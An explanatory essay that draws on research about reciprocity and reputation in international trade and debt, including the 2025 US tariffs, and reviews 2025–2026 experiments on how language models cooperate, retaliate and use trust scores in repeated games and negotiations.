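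China responded to American tariffs in April 2025 with specific reciprocity. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese goods to 84% and then to 125%, and China matched each increase, according to WITA, an association for people who work in international trade.

Keohane concluded that both kinds of reciprocity have weaknesses and neither guarantees cooperation. Matching another state's actions is easy to verify but can lead to escalation, while looser obligations can let a state take more than it gives. He thought trade institutions could combine some of the advantages of each. The WTO is an example, since it mixes matched concessions with equal treatment for all members.

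If the minister raises the steel tariff and the neighbour retaliates with its own tariffs, that would be specific reciprocity. The country might also lose diffuse reciprocity. For example, several governments might decline a year later to support its candidate for an international post. That loss would be much harder for an adviser to forecast than the tariffs, and nobody would announce it as retaliation.

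### Evidence from debts, treaties and military disputes

Sovereign debt is a useful test because foreign lenders can seldom force a government to repay. In *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt*, Tomz (2007) draws on three centuries of lending to argue that concern for their reputation leads governments to repay. In his theory, investors treat new borrowers differently from experienced ones, and a government's reputation changes when it doesn't act as investors expected.

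More recent data suggest that lenders penalize default heavily but rarely cut off credit entirely. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) examined all 54,881 loans and bonds that 120 emerging and developing economies issued to private foreign creditors since 1970. Governments almost always kept some access to credit, even while in default, but they borrowed from fewer creditors, and their new borrowing fell by more than 50% for over a decade. Some of that decline may reflect the economic trouble that led to the default, since lenders also avoid countries they trust but consider too poor to repay.

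In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman applies similar reasoning to treaties, arguing that a good reputation makes a state's promises more credible and so lets it obtain larger concessions. He treats reputation as an estimate of how much a state would give up to keep its word. Suppose observers expect one country to comply at a cost of up to $500 million and another only up to $100 million. If complying would cost each of them $300 million and both broke the treaty, only the first country would surprise observers and damage its reputation.

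A state's reputation therefore changes little when it behaves as others expect. A government would lose no reputation by failing to carry out an environmental treaty during a civil war, and Iceland would gain none by keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Guzman argues that reputation can tip a close decision but not outweigh a very large gain. His essay sets out a theory and does not measure the effect.

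In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) examined whether one country started a dispute with another in each year, using a record of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001 that ranged from threats to wars. They gave the target a bad reputation if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. Both scores faded to zero over ten years. They also accounted for power, distance, alliances, form of government and how many disputes the target had recently been in.

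| Target's record | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same comparison, counting only challengers to whom it had not yielded | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge also over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory by force for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

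Countries therefore seem to learn from disputes they had no part in, though less than the countries involved do. Yielding in other kinds of dispute had no statistically significant effect on new territorial challenges. A country's record still mattered after its leader changed.

These are correlations, and states that yield may be vulnerable in ways the study did not measure, though the main result held after accounting for fixed differences between pairs of countries. A bigger problem for the steel case is that the study concerns a reputation for resolve, meaning willingness to risk war. A government that breaks a trade agreement and refuses to back down may look both more resolute and less trustworthy. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in the security policy website War on the Rocks, cite other research closer to promise-keeping, which found that states seek out partners who honour their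 alliances and offer them better terms.

### The case against reputation

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo were responding to scholars who had searched the historical record for reputations and found few. Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology to argue that leaders usually attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances, so retreating does not create a reputation for weakness. He thought leaders were more likely to attribute an adversary's unwelcome firmness to character, which makes a reputation for resolve possible.

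Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations in the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers used an opponent's past retreats to predict what it would do. They looked at its power and interests instead. If trade officials think the same way, those in a third country will consider what the minister's government stands to gain from the next agreement and pay little attention to the one it broke.

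Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that past conduct is one way leaders learn about other states' interests. They also argue that records from inside a crisis are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because by then leaders have absorbed the old information and are discussing what is new. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister believed that Britain had consistently made deals instead of using force since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight. A historian who read only the later statements would conclude that reputation had played no part.

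Another sceptic, replying to them in War on the Rocks, accepted that a state's record probably influences how potential adversaries see it, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. The remaining dispute is over how far a lesson from one case carries over to the next.

### Whose reputation, and for what?

Downs and Jones argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations. They compare the state to a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails to build a website. A neighbour who has known him for years will not let him teach programming, but will still trust him to look after the house.

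On this account, a breach should lower trust in another agreement only if keeping the two agreements becomes harder or easier for similar reasons, and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. If the minister's country breaks its steel agreement under pressure from domestic producers, a country negotiating over aluminium has reason to worry, but a military ally probably does not. A small trading partner should worry more than a large one, because the minister has less to lose by breaking an agreement with a small partner.

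Downs and Jones note that the same state often complies at very different rates with different agreements, which would be odd if every breach affected its reputation everywhere. They also distinguish reputation from retaliation by the victim. Researchers who confuse the two may recommend publicising breaches when only the victim's response has any effect. Guzman accepts that states may have separate reputations but argues that reputation still matters, because a state with a good record on trade has a reason to protect it in trade decisions.

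In *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), Rachel Brewster asks whether a reputation belongs to the state or to the government of the day. She observes that a government with two years left in office may ignore consequences that the country will face in ten, and that other states may expect its successor to behave differently. Her example is the American detention of suspected terrorists at Guantánamo Bay. If observers blamed the Bush administration's views, a new president could repair the country's reputation fairly easily. If they blamed the voters, repair would take several elections, and if they blamed the powers of the presidency, it might take a constitutional change.

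Brewster adds that a breach may show that a state's policy has changed without showing that the state disregards promises in general. For example, a newly elected Green government might break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, yet be more reliable than its predecessor on environmental treaties. The finding that new leaders inherit their predecessors' records in military disputes counts against the idea that elections erase a state's reputation. It does not address her point that governments may care less about that reputation than the state's interests warrant.

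### How trading partners responded to the 2025 tariffs

In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs of 10% on most goods from all countries and higher rates for 60 of them. It paused many of these tariffs for 90 days on the day they took effect, according to CITP, a British trade policy research centre. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) notes that the tariffs often disregarded earlier American trade commitments. They therefore show how partners respond to a powerful state that breaks its word. *The New Political Economy of US Trade* (Lake and Frieden, 2026) recounts that the Supreme Court later struck down many of the tariffs, but the administration enacted similar ones under other laws.

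Apart from China, few partners retaliated. Bacchus (2026), in *Why Isn't the World Retaliating against US Tariffs?*, argues that many are moving their trade to other countries instead. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (2026) estimates that the tariffs cost the United States up to $96.9 billion, or $110.0 billion including the retaliation that occurred. An adviser who had assumed equivalent retaliation by every partner would have reached a very different result, because that assumption lowers the model's best uniform American tariff from 15.7% to 5.6%. These cost estimates, like the near-zero one from Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, cover only current gains and losses, so they leave out any worse deals the United States might get several years from now.

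Partners kept signing agreements with the United States, but many committed them to little. The administration announced more than 20 deals in 2025. In *Before You Read the China Deal, Check the 2025 Trumpian Trade Deals*, Baldwin (2026) reports that several were never finished and that most signatories took a smaller share of American exports a year later. CSIS's *The Emperor’s Wardrobe Malfunction* describes the texts as mostly unenforceable frameworks and notes that some governments later denied agreeing to what Trump claimed. Partners may have avoided firm promises because they distrusted American ones. They may also have signed under pressure and never intended to do much, or the administration may have preferred quick announcements to detailed texts.

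Other economies have also been negotiating more with each other. ITIF attributes this to a wish to depend less on both the United States and China, so American conduct is at most part of the reason. The tariffs would also lead companies to look for other customers even if they fully trusted American promises. To isolate the effect of distrust, researchers would need to compare the terms the United States gets in later agreements with those of a similar country that had kept its commitments.

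Some observers tie the damage to the president. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations suggest that the new deals may last only as long as his time in office, although one of them also thinks American credibility on trade will be hard to rebuild. Such expectations can change, as they did with the earlier tariffs on China. *Credibility is Trade Policy* (Steinberg, 2026) uses trade flows to estimate how long firms expected those tariffs to last, which is possible because firms must invest before they export. During Trump's first term, firms seemed to regard the tariffs as temporary. By the end of Biden's term, they expected the tariffs to persist, because a president from the other party had largely kept them.

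The same research suggests that doubt about whether an agreement will last can reduce its value before anyone breaks it. The trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico will end unless all three countries agree to extend it. Steinberg argues that this gives firms less reason to invest, which makes the agreement less valuable than a permanent one with identical tariffs.

A poor record can also weaken threats. *The Tariff War That Wasn't* (Khor, 2026) gives Trump's pattern of backing down as one of three reasons the tariffs did less damage than economists had predicted.

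### What a competent adviser would tell the minister

A competent human adviser would first estimate how likely the neighbour is to retaliate, how soon, and against which exports. Many governments held back in 2025, so the adviser would not assume that retaliation is certain, and would ask whether the neighbour might quietly trade more with other countries instead. These estimates determine whether the neighbour's likely response alone is reason enough to keep the agreement.

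The adviser would then name the other countries with a reason to care. The country negotiating its own agreement comes first, especially if that agreement covers industries under similar pressure from imports. The adviser would check whether a safeguard clause permits the tariff, because a lawful and expected increase should do much less harm to the country's reputation. If some harms will come after the next election, the memo should include them, however much weight the minister gives them.

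A good adviser would admit that nobody can reliably quantify the reputational loss, but would still judge whether it is large enough to affect the decision. For example, if the third country is about to sign a deal worth far more than the tariff revenue, the adviser would probably recommend waiting, even if the neighbour's retaliation would do little harm.

A model falls short of this standard if it never mentions the third country. It also falls short if it warns that one steel tariff will destroy the imposing country's credibility everywhere, since the evidence suggests most of the damage would be confined to similar agreements.

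## Do language models reciprocate in repeated games?

To advise the minister well, a model has to anticipate how a partner will later respond to a move made today. Repeated games test a simple form of this skill, with the model as the player. A model may cooperate because its partner cooperated in the last round, or because it works out that defecting now would lose it more in later rounds than it gains. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, many models reciprocated their partner's last move, but only some also took later rounds into account.

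### What happens as the future shrinks

A model that looks ahead should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this with tournaments whose matches had different chances of ending. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every player played every other, and strategies that scored above average in one of the five phases could gain copies in the next. Before each move, a model saw the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after that round, and its history with that partner. It was told to maximise its total score.

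The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation from a continuation probability of 0.5 and tit-for-tat from two-thirds. The more advanced pair of models cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of ending after each round | Continuation probability | Position against the 0.5 threshold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | Well above | 85.2% | 87.6% |
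| 25% | 0.75 | Above | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | Below | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts for a far-sighted player, cooperating in most rounds when the continuation probability was above the threshold and almost never when it was below. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the condition that gave it the least reason to. The older models differed in a similar way. When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

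Short matches explain part of GPT-4o mini's rise to 95.7%. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, a match averages 1.3 rounds, so most moves are opening moves. A player that opens by cooperating and retaliates later will have a higher cooperation rate in short matches because it has fewer chances to retaliate. That doesn't explain why the model opened by cooperating when the match would probably end after one round.

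This leniency hurt OpenAI's model, which had died out by the third phase of the 75% tournament, while Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. Their average scores per move were close, at 2.17 and 2.21, but the tournament rewarded any strategy that beat the average.

The models also wrote a short rationale for each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 rationales. Gemini mentioned the length of the game in about 95% of its sampled rationales, and OpenAI's models did so in 76% of theirs. In one rationale from the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini noted that the game was likely to end but cooperated anyway, to build trust in case it continued. A model can mention the future without giving it the right weight. An adviser could do the same by adding a sentence about long-term relations to every memo, whether the agreement had three weeks or twenty years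 left.

Gemini made mistakes too. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, it cooperated in only 70% of its moves against grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after a defection. One defection against it gains 2 points and forfeits up to 18. Gemini could not have known at the outset which strategy it faced, but by defecting it risked that loss. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences between conditions may be chance.

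### The same game played by students and models

Human players are a useful comparison because they don't follow the theory exactly either. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) put six models through an experiment with human players that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had published in 2005. They told each model in the prompt that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some games had a stated probability of continuing after each round, while others had a fixed number of rounds announced in the prompt. The average lengths matched, so a continuation probability of 0.75 corresponded to a fixed game of four rounds.

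With payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, the threshold for grim trigger is (100 − 65) / (100 − 35), or about 0.54. A continuation probability of 0.5 is just below this threshold, and only 0.75 is above it.

| Ending | People | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| One round, announced | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Continuation probability 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Two rounds, announced | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| Continuation probability 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% |
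| Four rounds, announced | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| Continuation probability 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% |

People cooperated more when another round was more likely, and more when they didn't know which round would be the last than when they did. The models' average cooperation rate barely changed between continuation probabilities of 0 and 0.75. A game with a continuation probability of 0 is identical to a game announced as having one round, yet the models cooperated twice as often when the game was described the first way. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning possible future rounds in the prompt triggered a habit of cooperating.

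The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Probability 0 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.75 | Four rounds, announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| o1 | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

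The results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are consistent with treating each round as a one-shot game. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and both defected nearly every time, even when the game was expected to last long enough to support cooperation. Claude 3.5 cooperated often in games with an uncertain end, but its cooperation fell to about 30% when the prompt announced four rounds, so its behavior depended on the instructions. None of the six models shows the steady rise in cooperation seen in people.

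The experiment's design may have hidden some of the models' foresight. The models played in mixed groups, so a cooperative model often met partners that defected, such as o1, and longer games gave it more defections to respond to. That could explain GPT-4o's drop in cooperation at 0.75, but not why o1 defected in the first place. The samples were also small, with at most 32 choices per model in the single-round games.

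### Five games above their thresholds

Later experiments by Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that people do not always cooperate, even when the future is long enough to support cooperation. Much depends on what each player expects the other to do. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, draws on this work and tries to remove uncertainty about the partner with a prompt that describes a cooperative strategy, including how it punishes defection, and encourages the model to expect its partner to follow that strategy.

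Kang used five games and calculated the lowest continuation probability that supports cooperation in each:

| Game | What is at stake | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Two players want to match but prefer different options | 0 |
| Promotions | Two brands do best by taking turns to discount | 0.16 |
| Lemons | A seller can pass off poor goods on a trusting buyer | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting | 0.40 |
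| Samaritan's dilemma | Someone receiving help would rather not work | 0.50 |

The prisoner's dilemma has a lower threshold here than in the tariff game because mutual defection yields 0 instead of 1. Its threshold assumes permanent punishment. The strategy in the prompt retaliates for three rounds, which would raise the threshold only to about 0.42. All five games lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with a probability of 0.75, which is above every threshold. Kang also pairs them with fixed-length versions to test whether cooperation depends on the open end. The scores below come from the open-ended games.

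Copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played each other in three ways. In direct play, the model chose a move with its reasoning switched off. In predict-then-act play, it predicted its partner's next move and then chose its own. In the planning version, it picked its partner's likely strategy from a list. Ordinary code then simulated future rounds and chose the move with the best long-run result.

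Kang measured how closely play in rounds 190 to 200 followed the cooperative path. Direct play and predict-then-act play scored 0% in all five games, while the planning version scored between 99.5% and 100%. When the players had to infer their payoffs from noisy results, the planning version still scored 73% to 79%, while the other two scored no more than 15%.

The procedures partly produced the zeros, which makes them weaker evidence for one-shot reasoning than they look. The predict-then-act prompt told the model to imagine the outcome of each move given its prediction, then choose the better one. In a prisoner's dilemma, that comparison favours defection every time, because it covers only the current round. In direct play, a reasoning model had to play without its reasoning. The planning version succeeded largely because code added up the future payoffs. Kang's experiment shows that this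 model needed help to cooperate, but not whether it could have found the long-run answer if Kang had let it reason freely.

Predict-then-act prompting comes from earlier research on GPT-4 by Elif Akata and colleagues. Several generations of models have followed GPT-4, so that research is now historical.

### When the last round is announced

Telling players when a game will end should undermine cooperation, although a player protecting its reputation may cooperate until shortly before the end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games where the prompt gave the number of rounds. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma used the usual payoffs. The partners included other models and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection.

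Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds. Its cooperation rate stayed above 54% through the ninth round, then dropped to 0% in the tenth. Affonso notes that this matches the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. Gemini's written reasoning also changed, from "trust" and "reputation" in the earlier rounds to "strategic" and "defect" in the last.

A one-shot experiment supports this reading. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that eight newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, defected essentially every time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Only the older GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Gemini 3 Flash defected when there was no later round, yet it cooperated in 57% of its moves in Affonso's games. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed. Still, neither one-shot reasoning nor agreeableness predicts both results.

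Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds and still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, when nobody could punish a defection. People typically cooperate in only 10% to 20% of last rounds. Foresight cannot explain cooperation in the last round, and the model's reasoning still referred to fairness and mutual benefit at that point. The decline from the first round is weak evidence of foresight, because some of the model's partners had already defected before the last round. Affonso adds that such models may not apply backward induction to the question.

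GPT-5 Nano cooperated at most 2.7% of the time in any round. It may have reasoned correctly backward from the announced final round or considered only the current round. Both explanations predict defection here, so distinguishing them would require an open-ended game.

Cooperation also changed sharply from one generation to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% of moves with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48%. Google's Flash models rose from 8% in version 2.0 to 57% in version 3. The lenient OpenAI model that died out in the 2025 tournament is therefore a poor guide to how its successors play. The strongest models available in December 2026 are newer than any in these studies and may play differently again.

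### How conditional cooperation rates reveal a strategy

A model's overall cooperation rate depends on both its inclinations and how its partners play. For example, a generous model playing against defectors and a harsh model playing against cooperators might both cooperate half the time. To separate these effects, researchers calculate conditional cooperation rates, which measure how often a player cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round.

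The first four rows of the table show simple strategies, whose definitions give each a different pattern. The last three rows come from a tournament in which Payne and Alloui-Cros had three models play against each other, a random player and a statistical strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round.

| Player | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
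|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

All three models almost always continued mutual cooperation but differed in what they did once it broke down. Gemini came close to grim trigger. Claude 3 Haiku usually cooperated again right after a partner had taken advantage of it, so a defector had a better than even chance of gaining another 5 points in the next round.

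In theory, a far-sighted state punishes cheating for long enough to cancel the gain from it, then returns to the agreement. Neither model fit this prediction, because Gemini rarely returned to the agreement and Claude often didn't punish at all. Gemini responded best to the length of the game, but in a trade dispute its severity could turn one misunderstanding into a long tariff war.

Gemini also became less forgiving in the tournaments with classic strategies when games were more likely to end. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, its cooperation rate fell from 3.4% to 1.7% after a partner had exploited it, and from 20% to 13% after it had exploited a partner. At 75%, it defected regardless of what had happened before.

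GPT-4o mini became more forgiving when the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, although its overall cooperation rate barely changed. Its cooperation rose from 16% to 19% after a partner had exploited it, and from 33% to 56% after it had exploited a partner. A far-sighted player would do the opposite, because it has less reason to repair a relationship that will probably end sooner. The changes may partly reflect which partners the model happened to be facing when cooperation broke down, because the rates average over all partners.

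Even so, in the 10% tournament, GPT-4o mini retaliated about 84% of the time after a partner exploited it. Its choices depended on what partners had done but depended little on how long the game would last, so a model can practise direct reciprocity without foresight.

### Do models treat different partners differently?

Scripted partners make reciprocity easier to measure because the experimenter controls how they respond. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds with two kinds of partner. The generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The extortionate partner often exploited cooperation but cooperated just enough to keep the other player interested.

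Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 based their choices mainly on how the partner played and what they had been told about its reputation. This is evidence that fairly recent models reciprocate, but not that they were maximising their long-run score. In a long game, cooperating with an extortionate partner usually earns more points than refusing, because the partner rewards cooperation a little. A player that refuses gives up points to avoid rewarding unfair treatment, as people often do.

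De Melo and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the payoffs, using a game where cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated almost every time, unlike the older ones. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others reliably defected.

The researchers compared the older models' results with human data. The partner's strategy accounted for 96% of the variation in Claude 3.5's choices that other factors did not explain, 72% for GPT-4o and 32% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 18% for people. People differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do, so the same response accounts for a smaller share of the variation in their choices. The figures therefore do not show that Claude 3.5 was five times as responsive as a person.

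Small open models, which anyone can download and run, are worse at distinguishing lasting relationships from passing ones. A partner who will return can punish a defection, so a far-sighted player should cooperate more with a fixed partner than with a new one each round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated more with fixed partners, while the models as a group cooperated slightly less. Three of the five models cooperated nearly all the time in both conditions, which fits agreeableness better than reciprocity but also left them little room to show an increase.

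### Alternation that looks like reciprocity

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that when a model keeps changing its move, many of the changes have nothing to do with reciprocity, though they may look like responses to its partner. The paper tested versions of Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that roughly measure a model's size), which are small models by current standards.

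19,200 pairs played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and three others with different incentives. In half the pairs, each player sent a one-sentence message before every move, which was not binding and had no direct effect on payoffs.

Players switched between cooperating and defecting in 63.8% of transitions between rounds without messages, and in 18.9% with messages. A player choosing at random would be expected to switch at most half the time, so the 63.8% rate suggests a regular pattern. Most Qwen and Granite players switched after every round.

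Tit-for-tat can produce alternation, but only when the two players are out of step. Suppose both play it:

| Opening moves | What follows |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both cooperate forever |
| Both defect | Both defect forever |
| One cooperates, one defects | They swap moves every round |

Many Qwen and Granite pairs instead alternated together, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. This is the opposite of tit-for-tat, in which two players who have just made the same move would both repeat it. With joint alternation, the conditional cooperation rate would be 0% after both players cooperated and 100% after both defected.

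Lorè and colleagues counted this joint pattern in two of the other games, one of which was Harmony. Of the Harmony pairs in which both players alternated perfectly, 73% of the Qwen pairs and 59% of the Granite pairs made the same move in every round. Since cooperating is always best in Harmony, a strategic explanation is unlikely. These models may simply tend to avoid repeating their last answer. The researchers note that testing this would require presenting the history of play in different ways.

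The effect varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages reduced switching from 85% to 13% for Qwen and from 95% to 24% for Granite, but only from 44% to 22% for Gemma and from 52% to 36% for Falcon. Messages also increased cooperation across the four games by 18 to 23 percentage points. Even meaningless text added to the prompt made Qwen's choices somewhat steadier, so the effect of messages may not be entirely due to growing trust.

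The models' responses to messages did depend on how their partners had behaved. The researchers kept the history fixed and varied whether a message stressed mutual benefit or self-interest. For Gemma, a selfish message made switching more likely if the partner had just cooperated and less likely if the partner had just defected. So a partner's behavior may influence even a model that often fails to reciprocate.

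### What a model registers about its opponent

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines how a model goes from registering its partner's moves to choosing a reply. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 played the standard prisoner's dilemma against five fixed opponents. The prompt stated a 70% chance of another round and showed up to ten previous rounds. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers stopped it and measured which opponent it inferred it was facing and which move it favoured.

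| Opponent | Correctly identified after reasoning | Probability of the best move before reasoning | Probability of the best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning mostly made the model more likely to defect, whichever opponent it faced. This appears to help against every opponent except tit-for-tat, because defecting is the best reply to the first three, and to grim trigger once the model has defected against it. Tit-for-tat is the only opponent with whom the model should keep cooperating.

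The model's mistake about tit-for-tat was understandable, because it saw only the last ten rounds, and after a run of mutual defection tit-for-tat looks exactly like constant defection. It increasingly concluded that its partner would never cooperate, so it kept defecting, which made the partner defect too. In 95% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly at some earlier point and then reasoned its way to the wrong answer. Research on earlier models, including work by Akata and colleagues, also found that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal.

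Tirapongprasert and colleagues translated the model's internal activity into words the model was likely to produce. In about 71% of rounds, words about punishment appeared in these translations but not in the model's written reasoning. The translations included such words for 70% of reasoning segments when the opponent played tit-for-tat, compared with 59% when it always cooperated and 56% when it always defected. However, the figure was highest, at 74%, when the opponent played randomly, so the model did not reliably distinguish retaliation from random play.

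Cooperating once after mutual defection could have shown whether the partner always defects or plays tit-for-tat. With these payoffs and a 70% chance of another round, this move loses 1 point if the partner always defects. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates in reply, and the model can then rebuild cooperation for an expected gain of about 3.6 points, even if it defects while waiting for the reply. The attempt is worthwhile unless the probability assigned to tit-for-tat is below about 22%. A minister in a tariff war faces a similar choice, because it is unclear whether a neighbour would lower its tariff in return until somebody makes the first reduction.

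## Do language models protect or use a reputation with third parties?

In most of the repeated games described so far, defecting harmed a model only if its partner retaliated. By imposing the steel tariff, the minister's government could also lose the trust of the third country that is negotiating its own agreement.

The third country *uses* the reputation of the minister's government when it judges that government by how it treated the neighbour. The government *protects* its reputation when it forgoes the tariff because the third country is watching. An adviser has to anticipate the third country's judgement and count it as a drawback of the tariff.

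Using others' reputations and protecting one's own need separate tests, because a model could do one without the other. For example, it might refuse to deal with known cheats but cheat whenever it expects to gain. An experimenter can test whether a model uses reputations by changing a partner's record and checking whether the model treats that partner differently. The experimenter can test whether the model protects its own reputation by changing who will learn of its move and checking whether the move changes.

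### Can models identify a saboteur?

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use a reputation in negotiations among five parties, including a company, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety agency. In each game, a deal had to settle five issues with four options each, so 1,024 deals were possible. Each party had private scores for the options and a minimum total it would accept. One party secretly wanted no deal.

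A deal needed four of the five votes, so the honest parties could pass one without the saboteur. Every game had at least seven possible deals that met all the honest parties' minimums. The same five parties played 20 games in a row, and each condition had ten of these 20-game runs. The only information that carried over between games was each party's trust scores for the other four, from 0 to 1. Each party based its scores on everyone's proposals and votes, so they reflected how a counterpart had treated the whole group.

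The researchers compared three ways of scoring trust. In the beta reputation system, the model counts a counterpart's helpful and obstructive acts, and a formula converts the counts into a score. In its simplest form, the formula is

trust = (helpful acts + 1) / (helpful acts + obstructive acts + 2)

A stranger therefore starts at 0.5, and a counterpart with six helpful acts and one obstructive act gets 7/9, or about 0.78. In the rubric method, the model rates each counterpart on five fixed measures, such as how often it rejected deals that most others accepted. In the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria.

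Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast because the other models they tried either agreed nearly every time or often accepted deals below their own minimum. In the main setting, which had two hard bargainers and two parties that were more accommodating, the honest parties gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. They would have done so 25% of the time by guessing at random.

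No method was best for both models. Over all 20 games, Gemini identified the saboteur 98% of the time with its own criteria and 74–77% of the time with the rubric. Grok identified the saboteur 96–97% of the time with the rubric and 75–89% of the time with its own criteria. The beta system came second for both models, at about 90–95%.

### Why accurate trust brought few extra agreements

Some agents saw only their trust scores, while others also received instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows how often games ended in a deal when the models chose their own criteria for trust:

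| Model and setting | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Scores alone did not significantly increase agreement under any of the three methods. Scores and instructions together significantly increased Grok's agreement, by 12 and 23 percentage points compared with no scores. Gemini's agreement increased less, although it identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok when both used their own criteria.

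The instructions helped only when the scores were informative. With random scores or scores all set to 0.5, the instructions did not significantly improve agreement. In another test, Grok received the instructions along with the scores it had formed without them. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points in the setting with one hard bargainer, so its original scores already showed whom to distrust, but Grok had not acted on them. The gains with two hard bargainers were too small to be conclusive.

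The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failure. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, a deal acceptable to every honest party fell through because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting against it. That bargainer usually distrusted the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of such cases that the saboteur's expected vote against the deal made its own vote decisive. An adviser could make the same mistake by noting that a third country will distrust the government and then recommending the tariff as if that distrust had no consequences.

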